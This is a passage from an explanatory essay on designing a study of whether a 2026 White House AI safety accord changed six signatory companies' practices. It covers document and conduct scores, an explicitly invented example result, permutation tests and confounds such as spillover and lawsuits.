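This is harder than usual because part of the commitment is unfinished. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the "key areas" the internal controls should monitor are not yet fully defined. The researcher can use the areas the accord does name: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking. If the task force later publishes a narrower list, the study can report a second score based on it.

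The rules also have to define who counts as an external auditor. The accord covers evaluators as well as auditors, so CAISI might qualify. A reasonable rule would give the document point for naming any outside body, but give the conduct point only if that body assessed the company's controls, because testing a model's abilities does not show whether the controls work.

The researcher should first follow up on January 1 and February 1, 2027, archiving every relevant page on both dates. These checks can cover little more than documents. The researcher can better measure conduct at each company's first major release after January 31, and again in December 2027 and December 2028. The audits have no deadline, so the researcher needs to set one for the study, such as the end of 2027 for the first completed audit.

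Finally, the researcher should state what result would count against an effect. Suppose conduct scores run from 0 to 100 and the researcher considers 15 points the smallest improvement worth having. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect is below 15, the result is evidence against an effect of that size. If the interval includes both 0 and 15, the result is inconclusive. Without this rule, supporters of the accord could explain away a disappointing result by saying the benefits were too subtle to measure.

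### An invented result

The scores below are invented. They show the averages in mid-September 2026 and December 2027 for six signatories and four comparison companies.

| Average score out of 100 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: signatories | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Documents: comparison companies | 38 | 50 | +12 |
| Conduct: signatories | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Conduct: comparison companies | 30 | 35 | +5 |

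Subtracting the comparison companies' change from the signatories' change gives an estimated effect of 28 points on documents and one point on conduct. The most likely explanation for this gap is paper compliance, which a study that scored only documents would have reported as a large success.

There are four possible combinations of results. "Higher" in this table means that the signatories improved clearly more than the comparison companies.

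| Documents | Conduct | Likeliest explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The accord changed practice | Something else affected the signatories more |
| Higher | Similar | Paper compliance | Practice will change later, or the indicators missed it |
| Similar | Higher | Companies changed without publicizing it | The change had nothing to do with the accord |
| Similar | Similar | The accord had no effect | The comparison companies followed it too |

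Internal records can help the researcher choose between the explanations. If both scores rose, the researcher should look for a budget request or test plan that cites the accord. If only documents improved, the researcher should check whether the company has hired people or bought equipment for controls that are not yet running. If it has done neither a year after the deadline, delay alone is unlikely to be the explanation.

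The result is easiest to misread when a company's conduct improves but its documents don't. Its lawyers may advise it to say little while it faces lawsuits, even as its engineers make real changes. But if nobody at the company can connect those changes to the accord, the July breakouts are a more plausible cause.

### How much ten companies can show

With so few companies, a permutation test is a sensible way to judge whether luck could explain a result. It starts from the assumption that signing made no difference, so each company would have changed by the same amount in either group. The researcher then calculates the gap for every possible way of labeling six of the ten companies as signatories. There are

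(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 210

ways to choose the four comparison companies, and therefore 210 possible gaps. The one-sided *p*-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the real one.

The invented averages could come from these changes in individual companies' scores:

| | Six signatories | Four comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 55, 48, 42, 38, 32, 25 | 20, 14, 10, 4 |
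| Conduct | 18, 10, 6, 3, 1, −2 | 11, 7, 2, 0 |

For documents, every signatory improved more than every comparison company. None of the other 209 possible labelings gives a gap as large, so the *p*-value is 1/210, or about 0.005, the smallest the study could produce. For conduct, 93 of the 210 labelings give a gap of at least one point, so the *p*-value is 0.44.

Even with a *p*-value of 0.44, the accord could have made conduct somewhat worse or noticeably better. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +11 points, although it is only approximate with ten companies. But the whole interval is below 15 points, so under the rule set before the deadline, the result counts against an effect large enough to matter.

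It is better to choose one overall conduct score as the main outcome and treat the separate indicators as clues than to test each indicator on its own. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 11 indicators, the threshold is 0.0045. The smallest p-value the study can produce is 1/210, or about 0.0048, so no indicator could meet that threshold even if the accord had worked perfectly.

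Rare events provide even less statistical evidence. If two signatories delayed a release and no comparison company did, chance alone would put both delays among the signatories one time in three:

(6 × 5) / (10 × 9) = 1/3.

In that situation, the records of why each company delayed its release are worth more than the count.

A small *p*-value also doesn't remove the selection effect. The test assumes all 210 labelings are equally likely, as if someone had drawn the signatories by lot, but the companies chose whether to sign. For documents, the test makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out that the six companies were already planning to publish more. Using only Microsoft and Amazon as the comparison would reduce the number of labelings to 28 and raise the smallest possible *p*-value to 0.036.

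### Influence on other companies, early action and new laws

The accord may also change companies that did not sign it. Zuckerberg described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and customers who get used to seeing audits from OpenAI may ask Microsoft for one. If the accord raises signatories' conduct by *e* points and comparison companies' conduct by *s* points, the study will estimate

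*e* − *s*.

In the invented example, suppose four of the comparison companies' five points came from copying the signatories. The accord would then have raised the signatories' conduct by five points, not one. A researcher can check for such copying by seeing whether Microsoft and Amazon improved more than Cohere and Mistral, which have less reason to respond to a White House accord. Four companies are too few to settle the question, but a large difference would suggest that copying had distorted the comparison.

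The accord could also reduce the number of audits at the comparison companies. If six large companies all hire auditors in the same month, the few firms with the right expertise may have no time for anyone else. The accord's effect on the signatories would then look larger than it is.

The rules should also state in advance when Microsoft or Amazon would leave the comparison group if it decided to sign later.

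Early action by the companies makes the effect of the deadlines harder to measure than the effect of the accord. The companies had about a week's notice of the accord, but they knew what they had promised for more than two months before the December meeting fixed the dates. They also took part in that meeting and may have agreed only to dates they could easily meet. Comparing November with January would therefore miss much of what the accord changed, and a company that hired its auditor on time may have done so before there was a deadline. The mid-September baseline avoids both problems.

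The accord also overlaps with other government action. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House discussed a separate framework for vetting models before release with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but did not publish it. The framework may influence both groups, so subtracting the comparison companies' change could remove part of its effect from the estimate. But outsiders can't see which practices the framework covers, so they can't choose indicators it doesn't affect.

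Pressures on a single company are easier to account for, because the researcher can repeat the analysis without that company. For example, OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, as well as California's complaint, and might have tightened its controls without any accord. If the estimated effect disappears when OpenAI is excluded, it depended on a change at one company, and that change has several possible causes.

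The accord's demands also differ from those of existing law. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework but does not directly require outside evaluation, so if auditors gain better access, the law is a less likely cause than it would be if frameworks grew longer. That difference may not last. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord as saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." If Congress makes audits compulsory, the study should end its main comparison when companies start preparing for the law, which could be months before it passes.
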